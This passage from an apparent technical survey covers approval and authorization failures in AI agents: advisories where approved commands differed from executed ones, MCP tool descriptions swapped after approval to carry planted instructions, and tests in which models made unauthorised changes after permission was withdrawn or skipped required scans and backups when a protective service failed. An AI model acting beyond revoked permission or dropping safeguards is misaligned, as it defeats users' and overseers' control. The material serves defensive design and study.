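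Concord's perfect score depends on detecting every change. In these tests, all the changes came through one editing route, which Concord monitored. A supplier's website usually sends no notice when a price changes, so Concord would have to keep checking the page and could miss a change between checks. In an agent like Codex, repairing text near the beginning of the context would also force the server to reprocess everything after it.

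These experiments and the failed prompt warning in DynWeb suggest that developers shouldn't rely on telling an agent to be careful. Even with a warning, the agent still has to find the new fact and trust it over the old one. A better design for the purchasing assistant is to give the model the current price before it decides, and to have ordinary code compare the price with the limit before the payment.

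### An atomic action in the browser

Even ordinary code leaves a short interval between the comparison and the click. Jiang and colleagues propose two browser features to remove it. One is a limited freeze, which would briefly stop changes to one part of a page, such as the area around a button, while the system makes its final check and clicks. The rest of the page would keep working. The other is a conditional action, in which the agent would submit a click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position or a fingerprint of the relevant content. The browser would click only if the condition still held, and would otherwise return an error so that the agent could look again.

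The conditional action seems more useful than a brief freeze because a condition based on what the model originally saw covers the whole period from observation to action. A freeze protects only the last moment, so the system still has to find out what changed while the model was thinking. A condition could also reduce false alarms, since one that checks only the price and the order button wouldn't be affected by a change to an advertisement elsewhere on the page.

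Neither feature would reach beyond the browser. In DynWeb's ticket case, the purchase page doesn't display the latest price, so an agent that checks only that page can't detect the increase. The supplier's server sets the price the architecture firm pays, and that price may already have risen to $640 while the page still shows $540. At that point only the supplier's system can enforce the limit, by checking the relevant facts at the moment of the write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of test.

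## Approvals that do not cover what is finally run

An approval is a check in which a person, or a policy written in advance, permits a proposed action, such as a payment, before the agent carries it out. Programming agents rely heavily on approvals because a command on a developer's machine can do almost anything the developer can. Even a careful approval protects the user only if it covers what the agent then runs, and approvals in several widely used products failed to do this.

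### What an approval approves

In a typical product, an action appears in three forms. The product shows one to the person, stores another as the approved action, and later runs a third. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of programming agents, states the condition for a single concrete approval:

the action approved = the action executed.

Suppose the purchasing assistant asks the office manager to approve "Pay the drawing-software supplier". If the dialog leaves out the bank account, the manager approves the payment without seeing where the money will go. If the dialog shows the account and the amount but the software records only that payments to this supplier are approved, a later call could pay a different account, or $5,400 instead of $540, under the same approval.

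An approval may be stored as a name, the text shown on screen, or the object itself with all its arguments. A name is weak because, as with a Unix path name, someone can change what it refers to. Screen text is often shortened, so it may match more than one action. If the person also saw the object and its arguments, these are the best thing to store because the computer acts on them.

Equality is the wrong test for a standing permission, such as "any test command in this folder", because the person grants it before any particular command exists. *Approval Laundering* therefore separates the grant from each later call. If G is the set of actions the person agreed to and a is the action about to run, the test becomes

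a ∈ G.

This works only if the person and the software have the same set in mind.

Where a product has no independent limits on files, network access or identity, a faulty approval can expose everything the user has access to. *Approval Laundering* calls the approval step "the entire security boundary" of today's programming agents, which is too strong as a general claim. OpenAI, for instance, advises developers of security-testing agents to add such limits.

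### Seventeen fixed advisories

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Igor Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories about approvals that failed in this way. They concern Cursor, a code editor built for programming with AI; OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's machines; and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all seventeen flaws.

Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. The vendor's advisory or the public vulnerability record had to name a fixed version, a permission (an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy), and a lasting effect that the permission did not cover. The rules excluded errors in parsing commands, approvals that someone forged or that the agent granted itself, and actions that ran without approval. Santos-Grueiro also dropped four ambiguous advisories.

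In twelve of the seventeen cases, the product ran something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change to a script, a search path, a link, a configuration entry or a policy. Vendors filed four of the five, and none of the twelve, under CWE-367, MITRE's category for time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws. The split makes sense, because preventing outside changes after approval would have stopped only the five.

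| Product | What the permission covered | What could run | What the fix checks | Change in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A named tool server | The same entry with an edited command | New approval when the entry changes | Yes |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The script with new contents | Script matches a snapshot taken at approval | Yes |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The same action after the policy became stricter | Policy at the time of delivery | Yes |
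| OpenClaw | A command on the screen | A different program | Exact match with the command that runs | No |
| OpenClaw | A run on one machine | The same run on another machine | Approving and running machines match | No |
| Cursor | A command in an install dialog | The command with arguments the dialog hid | Dialog shows the arguments | No |
| Claude Code | A plug-in at a fixed version | Newer code under the same name | Code matches the fixed version | No |
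| Claude Code | A trusted folder | Automatic code from another folder | The link between the folders is genuine | No |

These cases can't show how often approvals fail, since Santos-Grueiro chose them because they failed. Thirteen of the seventeen come from OpenClaw, which may reflect how many advisories that project publishes as well as how its approvals worked. The selection also took some judgement. A language model that applied the same rules to all 21 candidates agreed with Santos-Grueiro on 18. The collection is more useful as a list of mistakes that vendors have acknowledged, and the advisories give more detail on several of them.

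### A name, a script and a line of text

Cursor lets a project list its tool servers in a configuration file and asks the user to approve each entry the first time it appears. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), someone who could edit a shared project could change the command behind an approved entry, and versions up to 1.2.4 would run the new command without asking again. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that this happened because Cursor stored the approval under the entry's name, without its command or arguments. They reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fixed version on July 29. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt. This is the only one of the five cases that the vendor did not file as TOCTOU. The record lists it as command injection,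 although the approval no longer matched the command.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), OpenClaw stored the exact text of an approved command but not the contents of any script it named. Someone could rewrite the script after the approval, and OpenClaw would run the new contents under the old permission. A first fix on March 7, 2026 tied approvals to file contents for shell scripts and a few other kinds. The next day, a maintainer found in a review that the fix had missed two script-running programs, and another fix on March 9 covered them.

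Within days, another advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), described script runners that OpenClaw still did not recognise. The fix relied on a list of known programs, so the weakness remained for any program not on the list. Microsoft had a similar problem when it protected Azure DevOps tools one at a time. A safer default is to refuse, or to ask again at each run, whenever the software can't tell which file a command will execute.

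According to GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), OpenClaw identified each approval by the text on the approver's screen. That text was a tidied version of the command, but the machine ran the original, and the two could refer to different programs even if no file had changed. The advisory rates this flaw 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the rewritten script. Tidying a command for display is reasonable, but the tidied text shouldn't be the record of what the approver agreed to. The fix compares the approval with the exact program and arguments that are about to run.

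Code added to protect the approval step can itself cause the command that runs to differ from the one approved. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) describes a version of OpenClaw in which such code rewrote certain commands and changed their meaning, so the screen could show a harmless command while a different local script ran. Any rewriting should therefore happen before the person sees the command.

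NIST's *CVE-2025-54133* says Cursor's install dialog left out the arguments of the command it was about to run. A user could read the whole dialog and click to continue without knowing what the arguments would do, so even a perfect record would not have helped. Cursor fixed this in the same release, version 1.3.

Trusting a folder is a broader approval that covers whatever the folder contains. According to the Nixpkgs security tracker's *Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir trust dialog bypass*, Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on an unvalidated file to check whether a folder was trusted. Such a broad approval is a risk even when the trust decision is correct. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites research on two programming agents in which a project's configuration files run code as soon as the user trusts the project, before any prompt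 to approve a command.

### Tool definitions that change after approval

The Cursor entry was a file on the user's side, but with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), much of what the model reads about a tool comes from a server that someone else may run. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) pointed out that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to a package index where an author first uploads harmless software and later adds harmful code. The new description can contain planted instructions, and users often see only a simplified version of it, so they may miss the change even if they look.

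Invariant Labs recommended pinning, in which the client stores a hash of the tool description the user approved and checks the current description against it before using the tool. *Introducing MCP-Scan* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a scanner with this feature, which the company released ten days later. The scanner contacts the servers only when someone runs it, so a change made after one scan goes unnoticed until the next. A client that makes the comparison every time it loads a tool list would detect such changes without waiting for a scan.

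Neither Cursor's repair nor a fixed address detects a change in what a server sends. Cursor asks for approval again when the command or arguments in the entry change, but a server can send a new description while the entry stays the same. Red Hat (2026) describes the same problem in Claude Code plug-ins that contain a server's address. What the server returns can change without an edit to the plug-in's code, so the change gets no review and triggers no automated tests.

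Pinning a tool's description doesn't prevent the tool's behavior from changing. A payment tool could keep its description word for word and start sending money to a different account. If the server is a program on the firm's own machine, the firm can pin the program as well. If the server is remote, the firm has to trust whoever runs it or check what each call does.

The current revision of the standard, from July 2026, makes changes to a server's tools easier to detect. According to the change list of the Model Context Protocol (2026), clients can opt in to notices when a server's tool list changes, and every tool list must carry a lifetime, a hint about how long the client may reuse its copy. Servers should also return their tools in a consistent order. The stated reason is caching, but a consistent order also helps with pinning, because reordering the list would otherwise change its hash.

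None of the listed changes requires a client to ask the user again. The server also supplies the notices and lifetimes, so a dishonest server could change a tool without sending a notice. These mechanisms are meant to keep honest servers and clients synchronized, and the client is still responsible for comparing the current tool with what the user approved.

Some clients may not act on notices at all. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user writes that the previous revision expected a client to fetch the tool list again after a notice, and that a client that doesn't do so mid-session is at fault. The thread also refers to a related report about Claude Code. One user's complaint is thin evidence of how current versions behave. The complaint is also about outdated descriptions, which can be safer than new ones, because the user approved the old text and a client that reloads at once may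 give the model text nobody has approved. A better client would reload the list, compare it with the approved version, and withhold any changed tool until someone has looked at it.

### What frameworks do with an approved call

Developers who build their own agents usually get their approval step from a framework. Santos-Grueiro examined how several frameworks, in versions current in October 2026, handle a call that someone has already approved.

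| Software | What happens when the approved call runs |
|---|---|
| LangChain's approval component, 1.4.4 | Matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list; rereads neither the approval policy nor outside facts |
| OpenHands SDK, 1.47.0 | Runs every waiting action after a confirmation; rereads neither the approval policy nor outside facts |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for Python, 0.23.1 | Looks up the decision for that call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |
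| Claude Code | According to its documentation, checks again where a file path leads when it opens the file |

The missing recheck matters more when approvals are slow. OpenAI's SDK lets an application store the state of a paused run and resume it whenever the decision arrives. The application might ask the office manager on Friday afternoon and get an answer on Monday morning.

On Monday, the fingerprint in OpenAI's SDK would confirm that the assistant is still making the same call, with the same account and amount. Neither it nor LangChain's component would detect that a colleague spent the studio budget over the weekend. The model couldn't catch this either, because the framework shows the state at the time of the model's request, waits for approval, and then runs the tool directly, without giving the model a turn to notice the change.

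Claude Code's recheck solves a different problem. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* mentions security vendors' reports of approval prompts that showed a path inside the user's workspace while a link redirected the write to another file. A fingerprint of the arguments can't catch this if the path in the call stays the same. Looking up the path again can catch it, but this only works for files. These measures are all worth having, but none covers everything an approval may depend on.

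Users can't always find out which measures they have. Santos-Grueiro notes that the Codex documentation doesn't state what a one-time approval is tied to. LangGraph, an agent workflow framework from the same company as LangChain, keeps an approval in its saved state with no expiry and no way to withdraw it. Developers can fill some of these gaps themselves, for example by using LangChain's documented hook around each tool call to add a check on the current facts.

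For security-testing agents, OpenAI also recommends showing the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. This is good advice for payments too. It addresses what the reviewer sees at approval, and a check at execution cannot fix a faulty display.

### Binding an approval to a digest

The general fix is to tie the approval to the content of the action with a digest, the output of a cryptographic hash function. The function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value.

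1. Before asking, the software assembles the complete action x: the program, its arguments, the folder it runs in, and the contents of any script it will execute.
2. It shows the action to the person and, if they agree, stores the digest H(x).
3. When the action is about to run, the software assembles it again as x′ and proceeds only if H(x′) = H(x).

If OpenClaw had done this from the start, the rewritten script would have produced a different digest and OpenClaw would have refused to run it. Another of its fixes goes further and binds an approval to the arguments, the folder and a digest of the environment (the settings a program inherits when it starts). There can still be an interval between computing the digest and running the file. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* cites a design that avoids this by issuing a single-use approval for the exact bytes that will run.

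A pinned version does the same job if the pin is a digest. In the version-control system Git, each saved version of a project has an identifier computed from its contents, while a branch name such as "main" refers to whatever version is newest. Red Hat warns that automated jobs that refer to shared code by branch run whatever is on the branch at the time. Even when the pin is a digest, the program has to check that the code it fetched matches it. In the Claude Code plug-in flaw, the user had approved an exact version, but Claude Code could fetch a branch that had the version's identifier as its name. The fix compares the fetched code's identifier with the pinned one.

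It is hard to decide how much an approval should cover. A script may load other files, and a build command may start a dozen programs that its text doesn't mention. *Approval Laundering* describes an approval that covers only the literal command, not what the command sets off. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* describes work by Tiwari and colleagues that also covers dependencies. In that work, an agent's claim about a piece of code carries a hash of the code and everything it relies on, and the claim lapses when any part changes. An approval could work the same way, but a large program depends on many files, and some of them change every day.

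Comparing digests also doesn't show whether the permission still stands. In OpenClaw, the queued action was unchanged, and only the operator's policy had become stricter. The same problem existed before AI agents. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2024 flaw in Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds, which could rerun an approved script after an administrator had withdrawn the approval. A product therefore has to check the current policy as well as compare the content.

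### Repeated prompts and approval fatigue

Exact binding produces more prompts. Suppose a programmer's agent runs tests 40 times a day on eight different test files, and edits the file before every run. If the programmer approves the test program once, there is one prompt. There are eight if approvals cover the exact arguments, and 40 if they also cover the contents of the files. At 15 seconds each, reading 40 prompts carefully takes ten minutes a day, and many people would start clicking without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

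A rough model makes the trade-off clearer. Let c be the share of harmful actions that bring up a prompt, and q the chance that the person notices the problem when prompted. The approval step then stops a share

c × q

of harmful actions. Suppose a loose approval has c = 0.3 and, because prompts are rare, q = 0.8. It stops 24%. Exact binding raises c to 1, so it does better as long as q stays above 0.24. If the person becomes so used to prompts that q falls to 0.2, the stricter system stops only 20% and also wastes more of their time. Binding can't rescue an approval that nobody reads.

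The advisories don't measure q, but they show what can go wrong when a product tries to spare its users repeated prompts. At least five of the twelve cases without an intervening change involve permissions that OpenClaw saved. OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026) describes one in which a user could choose "allow always" for a command that ran inside a wrapper, a small program that starts another one, for instance with a time limit. OpenClaw saved the permission for the wrapper instead of the program inside it, so the permission extended to other programs started the same way. With the fix, OpenClaw saves the permission for the inner program, and saves none when it can't safely work out what that program is. Until users could upgrade, the advisory suggested setting OpenClaw to ask every time, which brings back all the prompts that "allow always" was meant to avoid.

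Binding can also be too broad, so that harmless changes cancel a valid approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval was tied to the version of the whole support ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read blocked the agent's update. Such changes caused 16 of the 69 refusals across five models. In another test, checking only the facts relevant to each action let through nine harmless cases that a broader check had refused. When a person gives the approvals, each needless refusal could lead to another approval request.

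How strict an approval should be depends largely on how often the approved object changes. Cursor requires a new approval even for an extra space in a tool server's entry. This rule rarely interrupts anyone, because people seldom edit the list of servers, and it protects a lot, because an entry can run any command. The same rule would be close to useless for a test file that the agent edits 40 times a day. For the purchasing assistant, the manager's approval should fix the supplier and the bank account exactly but allow any price up to $600, so that a rise from $540 to $560 needs no new prompt but a different account number always does. Showing only the changes in a repeated prompt would probably also help, since a new account number is easy to miss among familiar details.

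Another response is to have a model answer most of the approval prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes such an approver for programming agents. It evaluates a command's recorded effects as well as its text. It also receives the user's task and the session history, and separately checks whether the command fits the task, touches secrets, weakens security controls, or sets something up to run later. If it allows the command, the system keeps the state the command has already produced. If it blocks the command, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative.

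This design avoids much of the binding problem because the system keeps the result that the approver examined instead of running the command again. It also replaces a tired person with a language model, which doesn't tire. But the history the model reads includes tool outputs that may contain planted text. It is instructed to treat everything it reads as evidence and never as orders, a distinction that models already find hard to keep. The approach also suits changes to local files better than payments. The system can discard an edited file if the approver objects, but discarding local state does not bring back money that has reached the supplier's bank.

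## Checking again at the moment of the effect

Even if the purchasing assistant checks the price, the budget and the manager's approval just before it pays, any of them can change before the payment goes through. Checking later only shortens the gap between the check and the payment. To remove the gap, the payment system has to test the conditions and make the payment in a single operation.

### Why a later check still leaves a gap

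A last-minute price lookup and the order that follows it are separate requests, so the price can still change between them. Zheng and colleagues measured how much such a separate check helps. Their test suite, ShiftGuard, runs sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role, on a real database. In the harshest version, another program changes the database after the check and before the write. Writing without a check produced an unsafe result in 45.5% of 3,520 trials, and checking first produced the same rate. The check stopped none of the dangerous changes because they happened after it had passed.

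A late check works much better when nobody deliberately times a change to fall between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts in one busy setting, while writes with a separate check were unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts in any setting. That may be good enough for restarting a job, but it is a weak guarantee for payments, because an attacker may be able to choose when the change happens and even a low failure rate adds up over many transactions.

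Database designers solved this problem long ago. Compare-and-swap writes a new value only if the current value still equals the one the caller expects, and nothing else can change the value between the comparison and the write. Conditional writes apply the same idea to stored records. A web server that supports the If-Match header makes a change only if the resource still matches the version the client named, and Amazon's DynamoDB database can make a write depend on a record's contents. An order with a built-in $600 limit would work the same way.

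A database can also lock a record so that other programs have to wait. This works well for a check that takes under a millisecond. It is impractical to hold a lock for several seconds while a model reasons, and even more so over a weekend while waiting for a manager to answer.

### Three guards and the $600 licence

An atomic write still needs a condition to check, and Zheng and colleagues compared three guards that run as part of the write. The any-change guard blocks the write if anything in the database has changed since the agent read it. The version guard blocks it if the particular record's version number has changed. The condition guard ignores version numbers and checks whether the declared safety conditions hold at the time of the write.

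| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Trials completed safely | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 0 | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version | 0 | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition | 0 | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |

The 80% depends on the test's mix of harmless changes, most of which altered the record in question, and another system's mix could be very different. But the guards ranked in the same order when changes arrived at random. With sixteen other programs writing and 70% of their changes harmless, the condition guard completed 77.8% of attempts safely, the version guard 33.5% and the any-change guard 3.5%.

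Now suppose the supplier's order system offers all three guards, and the assistant has read a price of $540.

| Change before the order arrives | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard (price at most $600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier edits another product | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Supplier rewrites the licence's description | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Price rises to $560 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
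| Price rises to $640 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Colleague spends the studio budget | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The condition guard does what the manager wants in the first four cases. All three guards fail in the last case because the budget is in the firm's accounting system, which the supplier's guards can't access.

The version guard's safety also depends on what supplies the version number. The guard let through no unsafe writes when the agent's software recorded the number at the time of reading, but 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when it relied on the number the model wrote in its request. For example, if the model reads version 17 but writes 18, and a dangerous change then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes ahead. Nearly all these failures came from Phi-4-mini, one of the three small models tested, which gave the wrong number in 43.7%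 of its proposals. A more accurate model would cause fewer failures, but there's little reason to rely on a model for the number when the software can record it.

### Conditions that nobody declared

Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the declared conditions left out. The condition guard let all five through in every trial. Three of them, such as an expired approval, changed the record itself, so the version and any-change guards blocked the write. In the other two, a job had started using a file that the agent was about to delete, or the computing quota had run out. None of the guards caught these two because the changes were recorded in other tables.

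The purchasing assistant could fail in the same way. If a colleague renewed the licence an hour ago, a condition that checks only the price would let the assistant buy it again. The version guard would probably stop the second purchase, provided the first one changed the record the guard checks. The guard refuses more actions, but this gives some protection against a developer's oversights.

Adding a missing condition may not be enough. When the researchers added a test for other jobs using the file, the deletion still went wrong in all 100 trials where a job was registering its use at that moment, because the database could evaluate the test against a slightly older snapshot. They fixed this by having both programs take the same lock before proceeding. None of the next 100 trials went wrong, and the median time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. This fix works only if every program that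 registers a use takes the lock.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle course between reacting to every change and trusting a short list of conditions. In its example, an agent is about to refund £80 under a limit of £100. The refund is still justified if the limit drops to £90, but not if it drops to £50, and it would be a duplicate if another worker had already issued one. The paper's system, ATR, records which facts each pending action relied on and retests only the conditions that a change affects. If a changed fact has no precise test, ATR makes the agent plan again or blocks the action. ATR gave the intended answer in all 210,000 runs, but those runs repeated just 15 cases, and developers had written the conditions by hand.

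Another test by Lyu and colleagues is directly relevant to the studio budget. They changed an outside refund policy after ATR had approved a refund. When the final write checked only the order's version, all 100 refunds went through. When it also checked the policy's version in the same operation, it rejected all 100. The runs repeat a single sequence of events, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it matters.

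### Budgets that several agents share

The budget is even harder to enforce when several agents spend from it. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) give the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to spend 1. Both requests correctly pass the check because 1 credit remains, but after both agents spend, the team's total is 11. In a test with 256 competing transfers and enough budget for 50, an ordinary policy engine that received the spending total with each request let through about 81. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, ties the check to the budget update and let through exactly 50.

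Waiting for human approval lengthens the interval between the check and the action. MasuGate can check the budget again when the manager answers, which prevents overspending, but another purchase may have used the money by then, making the approval useless. It can instead reserve the amount while the manager decides. In a test where a competing purchase was attempted during each wait, every approval was lost with rechecking and none were lost with reservations.

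This suggests that the architecture firm should set aside up to $600 of the studio budget before the assistant places the order, then release whatever the assistant doesn't spend. The supplier's system can't take part in the firm's database transaction, so the order also needs an identifier that prevents a repeated request from causing a second payment. The firm would have to check whether the order succeeded before releasing the money. Peng and Wu outline this procedure for outside services but leave its design and testing to future work.

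### Telling the agent why its action failed

Agents often retry an action after it is blocked. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after a block, in cases where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they were given the current record, to 5.2% when they were also told that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which condition. The guard would have blocked the retries anyway, but a clear explanation saves work and gives the agent a better chance of finding a permitted alternative.

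### Commit-time authorization

A guard on the price doesn't check whether the manager still approves the purchase. Igor Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the source of the seventeen advisories on faulty approvals, proposes a broader rule called commit-time authorization. At the commit point, the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect, at least one complete, current justification must authorize that exact effect. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence.

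| Evidence | What must be true at the commit point | For the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A permission for this exact effect is in force | The manager has not withdrawn approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the permission still hold | The price is at most $600 |
| Dependency | Required earlier steps have finished | Finance has confirmed the supplier's account |
| Binding | The request matches the permitted effect | The supplier, account and amount match |
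| Eligibility | The route to the effect is still open | Nobody has cancelled this run of the assistant |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other kinds apply where the action needs them.

All the evidence must belong to one justification. If J stands for a justification and k for a required kind of evidence, the rule is

∃J ∀k: the evidence of kind k in J is valid.

A system that checks each kind separately tests something weaker:

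∀k ∃J: the evidence of kind k in J is valid.

In the support ticket example, approval 3 is still granted but covers only the old version, while approval 4 covers the current version but the approver has revoked it. The weaker test allows the change because it combines the grant from approval 3 with the version number from approval 4. The stronger test rejects both approvals because it requires the grant and the current version number to come from the same one.

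Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, enforces this by requiring each piece of evidence to include the identifier of its justification. When the researcher removed the comparison of these identifiers in a constructed case, the unauthorised change went through. None of the seventeen advisories involved such a mixture, so this design error is plausible but not yet documented. The rule also avoids some needless refusals. If two managers have each approved the full payment and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough.

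The approval and the thing being changed often belong to different services, which can't easily act as one. In that case the approval service issues a reservation for the exact effect, which works once and expires after a set time. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same operation as the write. The price of this arrangement is that a withdrawal may not take effect at once. If the reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the write can still happen up to

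τ + 2ε

after the reservation was issued, even if the manager has changed their mind. A shorter lifetime narrows this window but makes more reservations expire unused.

The monitor added little delay. Compared with a simpler program enforcing the same policy, it added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the approval check on average, and less than 1 millisecond to the whole process. The whole process, which includes issuing and using the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, so coordinating two services adds considerably more delay than using a general-purpose monitor. Both delays are negligible next to several seconds of model reasoning.

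### What models do when permission disappears

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice a loss of permission themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The service didn't check authorization in these runs.

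| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Each entry is the number of runs in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change. Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked many of the requests.

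Part of the count in the first column is unavoidable, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by checking again, but the four models with complete results each made between 8 and 13 unauthorised changes.

Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with a notice happened because it sent the final write together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12 and Qwen in none.

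Even a model that always checks its permission can do so a moment before the permission ends, so the service has to check as well. The model's own check is best treated as a first filter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* assigns the model and the service these same roles, partly because a model's trained objective doesn't reliably match what its user has authorised.

Ordinary measures of success can miss the problem. On three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test suite, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorised change in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave full credit each time because it compared only the final state of the database.

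A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In a programming test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish working code after the owner had silently withdrawn permission for the production site. All 12 attempts reached production without an authorization check, and none did when there was one. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent published instead to a test site it had separate permission to use, as its instructions suggested.

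### What the proof assumes

Santos-Grueiro proved in the proof-checking language Lean that, in a model of the system, every effect has a complete and valid justification at the moment it happens. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Every protected effect goes through the service that performs the check.
- The check and the write are one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters to the permission.
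- The evidence is authentic, and whoever issues it does so honestly and never reuses an identifier.
- If two services are involved, their clocks agree to within a known margin.

A real system can violate any of these assumptions. If the assistant can also pay through a browser that bypasses the checking service, the first fails. If the policy omits the studio budget, the third fails, and the service will approve a payment the budget can't cover. The proof applies to the model, not to the Python programs that implement it, and it doesn't cover recovery from crashes.

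Rival tests are harder to interpret. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* reports that 44.5% of commits were invalid in its own rebuilt version of the monitor. Santos-Grueiro replies that the rebuilt version used a different policy and final service. If so, the figure is poor evidence against the original rule, though it suggests that implementation details matter a lot.

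### When the user revises the task

Users also change some permissions without mentioning others. The office manager might raise the limit to $650 but say nothing about the supplier or the budget. An agent that cancelled every earlier permission would have to ask about all of them again, while one that kept them all could still apply the old limit.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores permissions and facts as a network in which each item points to whatever depends on it. When an item changes, the system invalidates only that item and its dependants. Suppose a user has authorised flights for two passengers at up to $100 each, and then moves one passenger to another day, when the fare is $120. The system keeps the permission for the other booking and asks only whether the user will raise the limit for the passenger who moved. Only authenticated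 replies from the user can change a permission, so an e-mail that claims to raise the limit would have no effect.

The system also asks separately about consequences the user may have missed. For example, a user who pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate loses $152, and approving the payment doesn't count as approving the loss.

Across three models and 164 airline and retail tasks, the number of runs with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 out of 492. The success rate rose or stayed the same in five of the six model and domain combinations and fell slightly in the sixth. The users were simulated, and developers had to write the rules that link permissions to actions. The system rechecks everything on the agent's side just before it sends the call, so an outside price could still change before the order reaches the supplier, unless the supplier's system also enforces the limit.

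Fully withdrawing permission can be difficult. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that a task may already have queued messages, scheduled jobs or passed credentials to other agents. Stopping the assistant's program doesn't remove any of these, and cancelling its access token may not stop a payment that another service has already accepted for processing.

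One solution first retires a permission at its source, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Each service that could still act on the permission then installs a barrier against it, and the system accounts for work in transit between services. The system reports that the permission is inactive only when it has all the evidence. If it can't check a service, it reports "indeterminate", and it never counts a timeout as success.

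In small scripted tests, a late action still went through when the task was only cancelled, or when its permission was retired without a barrier. The action failed when the permission was retired and a barrier was in place. A barrier can't reverse a payment that has already gone through, and work may continue if another valid permission supports it.

### Security checks lost during recovery

An agent may also drop a safeguard when something breaks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied tasks in which an agent had to scan a file before uploading it, save a copy before editing, or validate access before querying a database. When they made the protective service fail, the agent went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. Including a comparison group with random failures, this happened in 50 cases, and the agent still completed its task in 39 of them.

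Many of the models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, so the rates may not carry over to current agents. A third of runs also lost a required protection even when nothing had failed, so the failures explain only part of the problem. Still, the purchasing assistant could plausibly decide to pay anyway because the service that confirms bank accounts is down.

Ma and colleagues' system, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the effect instead of to a particular sequence of tools. For example, an agent may use a different scanner, but it can't upload an unscanned file. When the agent proposes a recovery plan, ARGUS tries the steps in order on an isolated copy. This catches plans that contain the right steps in the wrong order, such as saving a backup after the original has changed. ARGUS then checks the current conditions again before each real action, because passing the trial doesn't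 authorise it.

In 864 runs with four models, protection was lost 97 times, always in the one-third of runs that did not use ARGUS. Blocking alone left some tasks unfinished. Under service failures, DeepSeek Flash safely completed 28 of 36 tasks with blocking alone. When it was also given guidance on permitted alternatives, it safely completed the task in all 35 runs that ended normally.

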